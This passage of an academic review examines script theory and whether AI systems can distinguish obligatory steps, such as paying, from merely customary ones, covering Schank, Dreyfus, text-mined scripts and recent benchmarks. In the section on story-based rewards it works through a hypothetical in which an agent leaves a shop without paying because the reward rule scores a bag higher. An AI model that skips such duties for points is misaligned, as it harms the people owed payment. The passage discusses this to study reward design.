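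But M-CONTRACT covers only what people owe because they have agreed to something. Shoppers in a queue haven't made a contract with each other, and a cashier's duty not to sell wine to a child comes from a statute. Someone who pockets a lemon without intending to buy it hasn't broken an agreement. A theory that covered all these duties would need several more societal structures, and Schank doesn't say which of their scenes would be compulsory.

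Schank's theory also treats a breach like any other surprise, as a failed expectation to be stored in memory. When the department store doesn't deliver, the failure is filed under the scene where it happened. When Legal Seafood asks for payment early, the failure is filed under the order of scenes. The theory then offers three repairs: altering the structure, reorganizing it or building a new one. These are sensible ways to learn how restaurants work. But a customer cheated by a shop is entitled to their money back, as well as needing a better prediction about the shop, and the theory has no way to represent that entitlement.

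Schank's longest example of learning shows how a norm can turn into practical advice. A customer orders rudely in a restaurant and doesn't get served. He first stores the memory of this failure with ordering in restaurants, but it moves up to the general ORDER scene because the line about stating one's order is copied directly from there. When the same thing happens in an auto parts store, he remembers the restaurant, looks for an explanation, and concludes that servers don't like rudeness. He corrects the ORDER scene, and every routine that uses it inherits the correction, so he now also knows to be polite when he asks his wife to cook him something.

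He has learned that rude orders don't work. Politeness would now be labelled goal-necessary, and the theory gives him no reason to be polite to a waiter who would have served him anyway. Many people do learn manners from bad results, so this isn't a flaw in the theory as an account of learning. But a record of successes and failures can leave out that rudeness wrongs the waiter, or at least that other people would condemn it.

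### What students agreed on

The Yale researchers wrote their scripts mostly from their own knowledge, and Cullingford describes the contents as what middle-class Americans commonly understand. Bower and colleagues checked whether people share such knowledge. They asked 161 students to list about 20 actions each, with between 24 and 37 students describing each activity. They compiled five lists from the answers, including the grocery list.

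The students agreed to a surprising extent. The 33 who wrote about restaurants mentioned 730 actions in total, and only four of these were mentioned by just one student. Visits to the doctor produced the least overlap, with 36 of 528 actions mentioned by just one student. Bower and colleagues also split each group in half and compared how often the two halves mentioned each action. The correlations ranged from 0.80 for the doctor to 0.88 for the restaurant, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

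This is good evidence that a fairly uniform group shares scripts. But like the grocery list, the other lists mix required steps with optional ones. On the restaurant list, looking at the menu was in the same top group as paying the bill. On the list for a doctor's visit, reading a magazine in the waiting room was in the top group, while paying the doctor isn't on the published list at all, perhaps because the bill came later or the participants' parents paid it. The list is therefore a poor guide to what a patient is obliged to do.

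Bower and colleagues report that in pilot work, people rated the most frequently mentioned events as the most important. This doesn't help much in identifying obligatory steps, because people were rating importance to the script, and an event such as eating can be central to a meal out without anyone being obliged to take part in it.

A second experiment asked 30 students to divide ten stories into their natural parts. Again they agreed closely, with correlations of 0.94 or more between the two halves of the group. In the restaurant story, David leaves the waitress a tip, goes over to the cashier and pays. No student drew a line after the tip, and only two drew one just before the payment. So the students saw tipping and paying as parts of a single closing scene, much as Schank had grouped them under "Exiting". People can presumably tell a tip from a bill when asked, but the way they divide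 a story doesn't show that they make this distinction.

The memory experiments support the idea that readers fill gaps as SAM did. Students read short stories based on scripts and later rated, from 1 to 7, how sure they were that they had read particular sentences. When they had read one story from a script, sentences from that story averaged 5.46 and false ones 1.71. Actions that belonged to the script but weren't in the story averaged 3.91, so readers half remembered actions they had only inferred. These ratings are evidence about what readers expect, but the experiment didn't compare required steps with optional ones, so it can't show whether an unmentioned payment is easier to "remember" than an unmentioned look at the menu.

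A final experiment came closer to the story of John and the dishes by adding interruptions to the scripts. Twenty-four students recalled 53% of the interruptions, compared with 38% of the ordinary script actions. Bower and colleagues took three kinds of interruption from Schank and Abelson. In an obstacle, something needed for the next action is missing, such as a menu the customer can read. In an error, an action has the wrong result, such as a hot dog instead of a hamburger. A distraction gives the customer a new goal, as when a waiter spills soup on them. All three are defined by their effect on the customer's plans, so a diner who intends to leave without paying, and does, has not been interrupted.

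The paper does use the word "obligatory", but with a different meaning. Bower and colleagues describe the server's role as a list of features, some obligatory and some optional. The server must be alive, and can be male or female. An obligatory feature here is a condition for filling a role in the script, similar to the requirement that buying include payment, rather than a duty that someone could breach.

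Bower and colleagues acknowledged that their method could miss some rules. They remark that traditional Japanese people rarely think to mention taking off their shoes before entering a Japanese restaurant, although a Western visitor notices it immediately. Their own restaurant script also left out when a customer may sit down with a stranger and how close the waiter stands. A rule that everybody follows may be too obvious to list, so a step's absence from a script isn't evidence that the step is optional.

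They raise another problem that bears directly on obligation, which is how scripts work in pretend settings. When actors eat in a restaurant on stage, the audience doesn't expect hot food or real money. The customer still orders, eats and pays in the usual sequence, but has no real duty to pay. Script theory did not explain how the theatre cancels some parts of a script and leaves others in place.

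### Dreyfus and the unwritten background

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that problems like these would defeat the attempt to write common sense down. *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992) renewed a critique of AI that first appeared in 1972, and its new introduction applied that critique to Cyc, a project to enter everyday knowledge into a computer as facts and rules. Scripts were open to the same argument, since they too were written descriptions of everyday situations.

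Dreyfus argued that to apply a rule, a person has to notice that it's relevant and see the present case as similar to the ones it was meant for. He held that people do this through bodily skill and a "background coping familiarity" with the situations they live in. A programmer could try to write this background down, but a computer would then need a way to determine when those facts were relevant. Dreyfus also thought it implausible that anyone could analyse the background into features, since people can pick out those features only because they already have the background. He added that people cope more easily as they learn to notice more about a situation, whereas adding facts to a database of frames and rules makes it harder to retrieve the relevant ones.

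*Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98* (1998), the outline of a talk in Houston, has an example that seems to concern the rule that a child who already has a toy won't want another of the same kind. It isn't clear where to store this rule, since it isn't really about birthday parties, household objects or gifts. It is also false for dollar bills, marbles and cookies. Those exceptions have exceptions, such as when a child has too many marbles or the cookie is gigantic, though a cookie monster would still want it.

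The rule that diners must pay has similar exceptions. It doesn't apply if the meal is on the house, a friend has already paid, or the customer is an actor on stage. If the card company declined the friend's payment, the diner still has to pay, unless the manager lets the matter go. No script of the 1970s listed all these exceptions, and a longer list would still be incomplete. English law doesn't list them either. The offence of leaving without paying depends on the word "dishonestly", which magistrates and juries apply case by case.

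Dreyfus was right that a competent customer knows more than a list of required steps, but the list is still useful. A label such as "obligatory, for a diner who has eaten and whom nobody has excused" records a judgement that people made using their background knowledge. A tester can check a model's answer against that label without first explaining how the people or the model reached their answers. Dreyfus's objection matters more for cases the labellers hadn't thought of. A model that answers correctly about the listed cases may still get these wrong, so a test should include circumstances that cancel a duty as well as ones that leave it in place.

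The sociologist H. M. Collins accepted many of Dreyfus's arguments. But in *Embedded or embodied?*, a review of the 1992 book, he objected that Dreyfus exempted science, technology and mathematics from his analysis of culture and social life, which created a false division between formal knowledge and informal social knowledge. If Collins is right, it would be a mistake to treat legal requirements as the easy, formal part of a script and manners as the only part that needs background knowledge. The word "dishonestly" in the statute supports him, since nobody could apply it without knowing how people normally behave in restaurants.

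Dreyfus also doubted neural networks, which include today's language models. He wrote in 1992 that the approach was probably getting its "deserved chance to fail". That forecast was wrong. Networks trained on text now handle a very wide range of everyday situations without anyone entering the facts by hand, which also weakens the argument that more knowledge must make retrieval harder.

His reason for doubt has held up better than the forecast. A network learns from examples, and the examples usually fit more than one generalization. Dreyfus illustrated this with a story about the US army training a network to spot tanks in a forest. The network did well at first but failed on new photographs, because the original pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, and it had learned to detect shadows. The story has circulated in several versions and may never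 have happened, but the danger is real. If nearly all the required steps in a model's training text are also common, the model could learn to recognise common steps and appear to have learned which steps are required.

Dreyfus also cited NETtalk, an early network that learned to read English text aloud. Researchers examining its internal activity found no higher-order features that appeared consistently when they retrained it from different starting points. He took this as a sign that skilled behaviour doesn't require a theory of the subject. For scripts, it suggests that a model might treat paying and basket-taking correctly without any single internal feature that means "obligatory". But one small network is weak evidence, and researchers would have to examine the internal activity of language models to find out.

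### Are scripts already rules?

Unlike SAM's designers, who used obligations to improve predictions, some philosophers hold that scripts and norms were never separate.

Bicchieri and McNally (2018) give the more cautious version in *Shrieking Sirens*, arguing that social norms are grounded in scripts and in schemata, which hold more general knowledge about kinds of people, things and situations. In Bicchieri's definition, a norm depends on expectations, and those expectations are tied to a situation. To expect someone to wait their turn, a shopper has to recognise a queue and know roughly how queues work. Bicchieri and McNally use this to explain why attempts to change harmful practices such as female genital cutting can fail when campaigners ignore how people understand the situation in which the norm applies.

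If Bicchieri and McNally are right, a model that doesn't know the script for queuing can't properly know the norm. Knowing the script doesn't guarantee knowing the norm, though, since a shopper could know exactly how queues proceed without knowing that anyone minds when somebody pushes in. Bicchieri and McNally also note that most of what they say applies to descriptive norms, which are patterns people follow because they expect others to, without anyone demanding it. A script therefore supports expectations about both what people do and what they should do, and doesn't by itself distinguish the two. Moral norms need separate treatment, since people typically want to follow them whatever others do.

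Eickers, in *Scripts and Social Cognition*, makes the stronger claim that scripts are normative, meaning that they tell people how others ought to act as well as how they are likely to act. Someone who orders a drink in a bar relies on norms of politeness, age limits and rules about serving people who are drunk. Eickers argues that people learn scripts by picking up norms and expectations about how they and others should act, rather than by rote, and usually don't notice that they are following a script. Eickers points out that asking a stranger in the street to hand over their bread would fail, whereas the same request works in a bakery. The customer doesn't need a theory of the baker's beliefs and desires, because the setting determines what each of them is supposed to do.

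Eickers adds that Schank and Abelson did not take social norms into account. This is a fair criticism of the restaurant script but too sweeping for the Yale work as a whole. Cullingford based predictions on mutual obligations in 1975, and Schank's rude customer learns a norm of politeness, though only as a way to get served. A better criticism is that neither Cullingford nor Schank gave norms any role beyond helping someone predict events or get what they want.

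The stronger claim explains why people react to a breach with indignation and not just puzzlement, but it makes too much of the script normative. Eickers describes the baker's response as relying on "a context-sensitive regularity that provides us with normative force", though many regularities have no such force. One of Eickers's own examples is a friend who is always loud in crowded bars and quiet at small gatherings. Knowing this helps people understand the friend, and Eickers counts such knowledge as part of a script, but the friend doesn't let anyone down by having a quiet evening in a bar.

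Eickers's script for buying bread also mixes different kinds of steps. The customer waits their turn, places an order, hands over money and gets change. Waiting is a social norm, ordering is a means to getting the bread, and paying is a legal duty. The bakery owes the customer change, but the customer doesn't have to take it. Calling the whole sequence normative doesn't distinguish these steps, and neither did calling it a causal chain.

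A normative script can also contain norms that many people reject. Eickers cites "boys don't cry" as a rule that affects how people see and treat a crying boy. An accurate description of what some communities expect would include this rule. But if a model's output presented it as an obligation without identifying whose expectation it was, the output would endorse the norm while appearing to describe it.

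Eickers's account allows a remedy because its scripts are nested. Each part of buying bread can have its own script, with its own norms, so waiting in the queue could carry an expectation that other customers enforce, while taking the change could carry none. But the theory doesn't provide a way to tell which parts have such norms. People can learn this from others, since customers in a queue soon object when someone pushes in.

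## What is lost when scripts are learned from text and stories

The Yale group wrote its scripts by hand, but everyday life contains too many routines to cover that way. Later researchers therefore derived scripts from other people's writing, first by counting events in ordinary text and then by paying people to write lists of steps and short stories. This produced scripts for many more routines, drawn from many more people. But people who write about a shopping trip choose which steps to mention, and those choices have little to do with which steps are obligatory.

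### Counting events in text

Chambers and Jurafsky published an influential counting method in 2008. Their program looked for events in a text that involved the same person, and built chains from the events that tended to occur together. The method rests on pointwise mutual information, as Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Script Knowledge from Pre-Trained Models*, note. This measure compares how often two events occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

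PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

As an invented example, suppose that somebody orders food in 1 passage out of 100, and somebody pays for something in 1 out of 50. By chance, both would occur in 1 passage out of 5,000. If they occur together in 1 out of 500, that is ten times the chance rate, and the score is log 10. Now suppose that tipping occurs in only 1 passage out of 1,000, and together with ordering in 1 out of 5,000. That is twenty times the chance rate, so tipping gets a higher score than paying, although paying accompanies ordering ten times as often. This happens because people pay in many places but tip in only a few. Steps score higher when they are distinctive of a routine, regardless of whether anyone has to take them.

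In *Learning Script Knowledge with Web Experiments* (2010), Regneri, Koller and Pinkal praised the results of methods like this for criminal proceedings, where journalists report arrests, charges and trials in order. But they pointed out that texts rarely spell out the events of scripts such as shopping, because everybody already knows them.

Gordon and Van Durme called the general problem reporting bias. People don't write about things in proportion to how often they happen, and they tend to leave out whatever goes without saying, which can easily include obligatory steps. A writer who says that John bought some lemons has no reason to add that he paid, but if John stole them, the local paper might report it. Payment could therefore be rare in writing about shops even if nearly all customers pay.

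### "He paid the cashier!"

Leaving out the payment also avoids a misunderstanding. Kravtchenko and Demberg (2022), in *Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences*, tested what readers conclude when someone mentions a step the readers would have assumed anyway. In one of their 24 stories, John comes home with groceries and chats with his roommate Susan, who tells another roommate, "John just came back from the grocery store. He paid the cashier!" Readers rated how often John usually pays, from 0 (never) to 100 (always). Other readers answered the same question without seeing Susan's remarks.

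Three experiments, each with 700 people, varied the wording. The ratings below are averages over all 24 stories, each with its own usual step.

| Wording of the remark | Rating without it | Rating with it |
|---|---|---|
| "He paid the cashier!" | 85.79 | 72.37 |
| "Oh yeah, and he paid the cashier." | 84.71 | 73.84 |
| "He paid the cashier." | 85.59 | 80.30 |

So telling readers that John paid made them think that he pays less often. The effect was much smaller when the remark ended with a plain full stop, presumably because nothing suggested that Susan had a point to make. Two comparisons support this explanation. Being told that John "got some apples!" hardly changed how often readers thought he buys apples. The ratings also barely changed when the story began by saying that John is usually broke and doesn't normally pay, because the remark about paying was then new information.

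In a 2023 follow-up study, Ryzhova and colleagues asked people to explain their ratings and found that readers were divided, not all slightly doubtful about John as the average of 72 might suggest. In about 46% of the explanations, people inferred that the step was unusual for the character, and their ratings averaged 52. Another 39% of the explanations described what people normally do, and the ratings that went with them averaged 94. Reporting an earlier version of the experiment in *Semantically underinformative utterances trigger pragmatic inferences*, Kravtchenko and Demberg (2015) noted that the remark would make sense if everyone already knew John to be a habitual shoplifter.

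Writers do mention obvious steps for other reasons. Kravtchenko and Demberg give the examples of showing when something happened ("After she entered the restaurant, she…") and returning to the routine after an interruption. How often payment appears in text may therefore depend on how often something interesting happens at the till.

None of this separates obligatory steps from customary ones. Kravtchenko and Demberg chose steps that were usual but that a person could conceivably omit, so they excluded steps like using a racket to play tennis. Their stories include paying for groceries, which is obligatory, and eating at a restaurant, which is only customary. The published averages combine the two kinds, so it remains unclear whether readers find it odder to be told about an obligatory step than a customary one.

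Language models reacted differently to the same stories. Kurch, Ryzhova and Demberg (2024), in *Large language models fail to derive atypicality inferences in a human-like manner*, gave them to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small version of Llama 3. Without worked examples, no model's ratings fell significantly after the redundant remark. Llama 3's average rose from 87.8 to 94.5, though this could have been chance. Between 29% and 49% of the models' explanations treated the remark as confirmation that the step was usual, an inference people rarely made. In the restaurant story, for instance, one explanation took "Mary ate there!" as a sign that Mary usually eats at restaurants.

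GPT-4 did better when given two worked examples. Its average fell from 96.2 to 84.1, close to the human drop. But when one of the two examples contained an ordinary, informative remark, the drop shrank to about four points, and GPT-4 no longer reliably distinguished redundant remarks from informative ones. Kurch and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 had probably been matching the pattern of the examples.

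The models had learned the script. When told that the story contained something redundant, GPT-4 identified it in all 24 cases. But the models seem not to have inferred that a writer who mentions something everybody knows has a reason for doing so. A reader who doesn't make that inference will take each mention of a payment as more evidence that people pay, and will learn nothing from the payments that writers left out. However, all three models are now old, and the experiment tested how they interpreted a single remark, so it is weak evidence about what a current model has learned from its training text.

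### Asking people for the steps

One way to avoid reporting bias is to ask people to state the obvious. Regneri and colleagues chose 22 activities and asked 25 people online to list the typical events of each in order, using 5 to 16 steps. They received 493 lists and discarded 15% of them, some because the writer had misunderstood the activity.

To combine the lists, they borrowed a technique that biologists use to compare DNA. A program lines the lists up side by side so that steps with similar meanings share a row. It adds a penalty for each gap and each mismatch within a row, and looks for an arrangement with a low total. Each row then becomes an event in a graph, and an arrow from one event to another means that the first "typically happens before" the second.

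The lists are much more explicit than ordinary text, but people still leave things out. Not every list for eating at a fast-food restaurant mentions eating. One list has 16 steps, including swiping a credit card, putting it away and taking the receipt, and ends when the customer gets a drink. Another list covers the whole transaction with "pay the bill". A count of such steps partly reflects how finely each person divided up the visit.

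The program also deletes any event that only one description supports. This is a sensible precaution, because 93% of the descriptions occurred only once in that exact wording and some of the leftovers were errors. But it also removes any required step that only one person thought of. If only one of 25 contributors remembers that buyers of certain medicines must show identification, the program deletes that step. Waiting in line, by contrast, stayed in the fast-food graph because several people mentioned it.

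Regneri and colleagues describe a script as events that "must occur in a certain order" to count as the activity. That would make the order part of the activity's definition, but the contributors had only described what typically happens. Nobody asked them what would happen if a step were missing.

DeScript, which Wanzare and colleagues released in 2016, is a larger collection of the same kind, with 100 lists for each of 40 activities. More lists give a better estimate of how often people mention a step, but they give no other information about it. One contributor's list for baking a cake includes both turning off the oven and mixing the frosting. The cake will be edible without either, but leaving the oven on could start a fire. An easy improvement would be to ask each contributor what would happen if somebody skipped each step.

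Researchers soon tried to get such lists from language models instead. In *What do Large Language Models Learn about Scripts?*, Sancheti and Rudinger tested GPT-2, BART and T5, which were already behind the best models of 2021. Without further training, BART and T5 produced nothing usable, and GPT-2 produced a list in which somebody serves the cake before putting it in the oven.

Sancheti and Rudinger then trained GPT-2 further on DeScript and added programs that removed irrelevant or repeated steps and corrected the order. On 14 new activities, 77% of the steps were relevant and 83% of neighbouring pairs were in the right order. Important steps were still missing, and some results made no sense, such as a plan for surfing the internet that began with renting a surfboard. The relevance filter also dropped "pay the fee/gratuity" from a list for attending a wedding. That was reasonable, since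 guests don't normally pay, but the filter had learned only whether a step belongs to an activity, and it would have applied the same criterion to a fee that guests did owe.

Jin and colleagues found that BERT, another early model, had different strengths. Without extra training, it could put the steps of a routine in a plausible order but could hardly pick out which steps belonged to the routine. They suspected that the second task was too unlike BERT's training exercises.

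Models no longer fail in these ways. Kurch and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which GPT-3 produced plausible scripts, and the models in their own experiment had clearly learned the usual steps of everyday routines. Current chatbots write competent instructions for baking a cake or taking a taxi.

### Rewarding an agent for following a story

Some researchers also used stories to control how an artificial agent behaves. Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Towards Learning From Stories*, used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives points for some of them, and gradually learns which course of action earns the most. Someone has to decide what earns points, and Harrison and Riedl proposed deriving the points from stories about people doing the task.

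Different people tell the same story in different ways, so the method first combines the stories into a plot graph. This has four parts:

- a set of events, such as withdrawing money;
- an order, shown by arrows, in which some events have to come before others, though not necessarily straight before them;
- exclusions, which are pairs of events that never occur in the same story;
- optional events, which a story may leave out.

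When a program builds the graph from a collection of stories, it normally uses those stories to identify which events are optional. The label therefore depends on what the storytellers mentioned, and optional events may not be customary steps. Harrison and Riedl call a story "legal" if it fits the graph, so a story about a bank robbery can be "legal" even though the robbery is a crime.

Harrison and Riedl ran their test in Pharmacy World, a simple grid containing a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent has to bring home either strong or weak drugs, preferably the strong ones. To buy the strong drugs, it needs money from the bank and a prescription from the doctor or the clinic. Each medical examination has a one in four chance of not producing a prescription. To buy the weak drugs, it needs only money. The agent can also steal what it needs, and they expected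 that an agent rewarded only for getting the strong drugs would steal, because that takes the fewest actions.

The graph for this errand generates 213 different stories. Harrison and Riedl arranged them in a branching tree with 827 points, so that the agent could keep track of which story it was in and which events could come next. The rewards were:

- for moving on to a new event in the story: 10 × (stories containing the event ÷ all stories);
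- for anything else: −1.

They defined an event's importance as the share of stories that include it, reasoning that storytellers mention an event more often when it matters more to the outcome. They chose the base value of 10 because it worked in Pharmacy World, and warned that other settings would probably need a different number.

After 200,000 rounds of practice, the agent went to the clinic for an examination, withdrew money from the bank, bought the strong drugs and went home. If the clinic didn't give it a prescription, it tried the doctor's office after going to the bank. If that failed too, it bought the weak drugs. It didn't steal in any of the three cases.

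This success is narrower than it sounds. Harrison and Riedl state that they built the graph by hand and also matched its events to the agent's actions by hand. The graph contains buying drugs but not stealing them, so they had decided that theft was unacceptable before the agent took its first step. The experiment showed that their reward rule could pass this decision on to the agent, but not that a program could extract the decision from stories.

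The rule has no special penalty for theft either. The agent loses one point for stealing the drugs, the same as for walking to the next square of the grid. It buys the drugs because buying advances the story and earns more points, so whether it steals depends on the point totals.

### When a bag earns more than a payment

An invented example shows what could happen if the counts came from real storytellers. Suppose that 100 people write about a trip to the shop. In their stories, 95 mention putting the goods in a bag, 92 mention paying, and 3 mention showing identification to buy wine. Nobody in any of the stories steals anything. Eight people just didn't bother to say that they had paid. Harrison and Riedl's rule then gives these rewards:

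| Step | Stories that mention it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Using a bag | 95 | 9.5 |
| Paying | 92 | 9.2 |
| Showing identification for wine | 3 | 0.3 |

The ranking normally does no harm, because the agent can both use a bag and pay, which earns it 18.7 points. But when it has time for only one, it uses the bag and leaves without paying, because using the bag earns 9.5 points and paying earns 9.2.

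Distance could have the same effect. Suppose the program marks paying as optional because eight stories lack it. If the only open till is ten extra moves away, the agent loses 10 points on the way and gains 9.2 on arrival, so it scores higher by not paying. It would also skip fetching a bag if that took ten extra moves. The agent would skip either step at about the same level of inconvenience, but a shopper should be far more willing to go without a bag than to leave without paying.

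The problem gets worse if a duty can be met in several ways. Suppose that half of the 92 people paid by card and half in cash, and that the program treats these as separate events. Each form of payment then occurs in 46 stories and earns 4.6 points, less than half the reward for the bag, even though the shopper is still obliged to pay.

A programmer could solve the problem in this shop by raising the reward for paying. But the programmer would already have to know that payment is obligatory, because the counts are higher for the bag than for payment.

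### Robbing a bank by the script

*Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016), a second study, used stories that other people had written. It presented Quixote, a system intended to help people who can't program create believable video game characters. Sixty people recruited online described how they thought a bank robbery would go, with three characters: John the robber, Sally the teller, and the police. In one story, John shows Sally his gun, demands the money, gets it and leaves. Sally calls the police, who catch John, and a court convicts him.

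A program grouped similar sentences into events and worked out the orders in which they could occur. The events were then matched to the 97 actions available to the characters, either automatically by similarity of wording or by hand. Quixote used a slightly different reward rule from Pharmacy World. An action that moved the story forward earned 2 points multiplied by its similarity to the event, and any other action lost 1 point. The reward did not depend directly on the share of stories containing an event.

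Harrison and Riedl judged results by whether they were "consistent", meaning that the characters' actions matched one of the training stories. They also tried two simple reward rules that ignored the stories.

| What earned the reward | What happened | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching any ending | The police arrive at once and arrest John before he takes the money | No |
| John leaving with the money | John opens the cash register, takes the money and walks out | No |
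| Following the stories, with events matched by hand | A robbery that follows one of the stories | Yes |
| Following the stories, with the loosest automatic matching | An odd robbery in which showing Sally the gun counts as many different events | Technically yes |

A result passes only if the characters carry out a robbery like those in the stories. The first result fails because it skips the robbery, even though that is the best outcome for the bank and Sally. The second fails because John takes the money without dealing with anyone, while in every story he deals with Sally or the police.

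This is the right standard for a game, since players expect a bank robber to rob the bank. But following a script can be very different from meeting an obligation. John can follow every usual step of a robbery and break the law with most of them. His obligations, such as leaving Sally alone and giving the money back, aren't in the script.

In the stories, people call the police and a court convicts John, which strongly hints that he is doing wrong. The storytellers wrote these consequences down, so reporting bias isn't to blame. Quixote loses the hints when it turns the stories into rewards. An arrest that moves the plot forward earns a reward just as a demand for money does, so punishment becomes one more thing that is supposed to happen. SAM had treated the theft on the subway in much the same way.

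### What the researchers claimed

Riedl and Harrison's claims for the approach went beyond game design. In the Georgia Tech press release *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), they presented Quixote as a way to align an AI's goals with human values. A robot sent to collect a prescription would learn to wait patiently in line and pay instead of robbing the pharmacy. According to the release, Quixote learns that it earns a reward "whenever it acts like the protagonist in a story".

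However, neither of the two published reward rules identifies a protagonist. In the robbery stories, the main character is John. The agent behaves well only if somebody first picks stories in which people behave well or, as in Pharmacy World, draws a graph that leaves out the bad behaviour. The Pharmacy World graph also omits waiting in line, so that experiment couldn't test whether the agent would respect a queue.

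There is still a serious argument for using stories. The companion paper, *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents*, argues that machines should learn human values because listing them exhaustively is so difficult. Even the exceptions to the rule that diners must pay are hard to list in full. People without technical training can supply stories, and stories are full of knowledge that nobody would think to put in a rule book. Somebody still has to choose suitable stories, but that is a much smaller job than writing down a society's values.

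Riedl called the technique "a primitive first step toward general moral reasoning" and thought it would work best for robots with a narrow purpose. R&D World's *Reading Robots May Learn Society's Ways* quotes the researchers as writing that an AI with a culture's values would avoid psychotic-appearing behaviour "except under the most extreme circumstances". People make a similar exception when they excuse a man who breaks into a pharmacy to save a life. But under the Pharmacy World rule, circumstances become extreme whenever the honest route loses more points than it earns, which could happen simply because the walk to the bank is long.

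The same group later trained a model on examples of bad behaviour as well as good. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) acknowledged that stories very rarely state the norms they contain. They used *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic in which Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus improperly, so each sentence comes with a label. After training on half of 1,387 sentences, a version of BERT classified 91% of the rest correctly, up from 61% before training. Human volunteers agreed with the comic 82% of the time.

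Labels like these record disapproval, which a plot graph leaves out, but they have only two values. Gallant's behaviour may include both duties and kindnesses that nobody could demand, and a harmless habit such as taking a basket doesn't clearly fit either label.

Frazier and colleagues also tested the model on plot ideas from a 1920s handbook for writers. They had people label each idea normative or non-normative by considering whether the behaviour would be surprising in context. That instruction confuses what is wrong with what is unusual. The raters may have partly ignored it, since they labelled a debtor forging a friend's signature non-normative, though this would not be very surprising in a melodrama. But the labels don't show whether a rater objected to an act or just hadn't expected it.

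## Testing whether models know which steps a goal needs

Labels of good and bad behaviour can leave it unclear what a rater objected to, so other researchers have tested something narrower. They measure whether a model recognises goal-necessary steps, which are those the goal fails without. Researchers usually call these steps "essential" or "required". Both words also fit paying for a meal, which is obligatory even though a person can eat without paying, so a high score can be mistaken for evidence that the model recognises obligations.

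### Essential steps

*Are All Steps Equally Important?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines a step as essential if the goal fails when the step fails. In its example, a student has to pass the qualifying exam to get a PhD but can usually do without an internship.

Wang and colleagues started from 1,000 random guides on wikiHow, a website of step-by-step instructions, and kept those with three to ten steps. Most steps in such guides are essential, so they paid crowdworkers to add steps that might happen along the way but weren't needed. Three trained research assistants then labelled each pair of a goal and a step, and the majority label was used. This produced 1,118 essential pairs and 397 non-essential ones. The assistants' agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.611, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of high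 quality, but the assistants could still have disagreed about a fair number of steps.

The score in the next table is the chance that a method rates a random essential step above a random non-essential one. The human figure comes from three ordinary annotators who labelled 200 of the pairs.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.500 |
| GPT-2, using how probable it found a sentence calling the step essential | 0.593 |
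| GPT-3 | 0.636 |
| GPT-4, added in a later version of the paper | 0.657 |
| People | 0.875 |

Wang and colleagues also tried counting how often the main verbs of the goal and the step occurred together in *New York Times* articles. This worked badly, partly, they suggest, because people seldom discuss which steps are essential. Reporting bias therefore seems to obscure which steps a goal needs, as well as people's obligations.

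The scores also depended on how precisely the goal was worded. wikiHow often adds a detail to a goal, such as "Microwave Toasting" for "Toast Sunflower Seeds". Without these details, the human score fell to 0.810 and GPT-4's to 0.628. This makes sense, because a microwave is essential to only one way of toasting seeds.

These model scores are now out of date, since GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later tests mostly use harder tasks. *CaT-BENCH* (2024) has 2,840 questions about 57 recipes, such as "Must Step 8 happen before Step 10?" *MATEO* (2026) has similar questions that use pictures as well as text. In one of its examples, the cook has to measure out raspberry juice before pouring it into a cup. "Must" in these questions means that one step depends on another, not that the cook has a duty to do it.

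### An event that is stated, negated or left out

A test can also look for signs that a reader has noticed a missing step, without asking about it. Hong, Ryzhova and colleagues (2024), in *Do large language models and humans have similar behaviors in causal inference*, wrote 21 short stories about everyday routines, each in three versions. In one story, Anne bakes a cake. In the first version she gets out the decorations, and in the second she realises that she doesn't have any. The third version doesn't mention decorations. In all three, she later adds star-shaped sprinkles.

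The experiment timed 251 people as they each read three stories, one passage at a time. The analysis covered 20 of the 21 stories because one had a typo. Readers slowed down at the later event when the story had ruled it out. When the story had simply left out the earlier event, they read on about as fast as when it had been stated. They seem to have inferred the missing event from the script, much as SAM did.

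Afterwards, readers rated how sure they were that the earlier event had happened, on a scale from 0 to 7. Their ratings averaged 6.41 when the story stated the event, 4.85 when the story left it out and 3.67 when the story negated it. So a reader can read past a gap easily without being convinced that the missing step took place.

For 20 language models, Hong and colleagues measured surprisal instead of reading time. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a word, so an unlikely word has a high surprisal:

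surprisal(word) = −log P(word | the story so far)

Eight of the larger models, including versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, gave the later event a higher surprisal when the story had ruled it out or left a gap than when the story had prepared for it. People found the event less surprising after the gap than after the contradiction, but none of the eight models reliably gave it a lower surprisal.

This likely happens because a sentence about having no cake decorations still mentions them, which makes "sprinkles" a more probable word later. When Hong and colleagues asked a version of GPT-3.5 directly whether the items were available, it answered correctly more than 90% of the time, so misunderstanding "no" doesn't fully explain the failure, at least for the newer models. All these models are old, and with a stricter correction for testing so many of them, the effect of negation would have remained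 statistically reliable for few besides the GPT-3.5 version that showed it most strongly.

One of the stories shows why a test like this can't replace a test of obligation. A man in a grocery store takes a shopping cart and later puts everything in it. Taking a cart is only customary, but the later event can't happen without it. Paying is obligatory, yet if the man discovers at the till that he has left his wallet at home, he can still wheel the cart out to his car. Readers might slow down at that because it is odd, but it is still possible without payment. People can skip many duties and carry on, which is partly why there are rules about them.

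### Judging whole plans

*How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) tested whole procedures, because a yes-or-no question about one step doesn't show whether a model would include that step when writing instructions. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to extract 351,162 procedures from 980,000 web pages and set aside 7,000 as a test, 500 on each of 14 topics ranging from food to crime and law.

The model under test gets a goal and a list of resources, and must write a plan with a set number of steps. A second model, the judge, compares the plan with the procedure from the web and looks for a critical failure, meaning an omission, contradiction, needless action or vague step serious enough to prevent the goal from being achieved or make the instructions unusable. A different order or an extra practical step is acceptable if it does no harm. The score is the share of plans in which the judge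 finds no critical failure.

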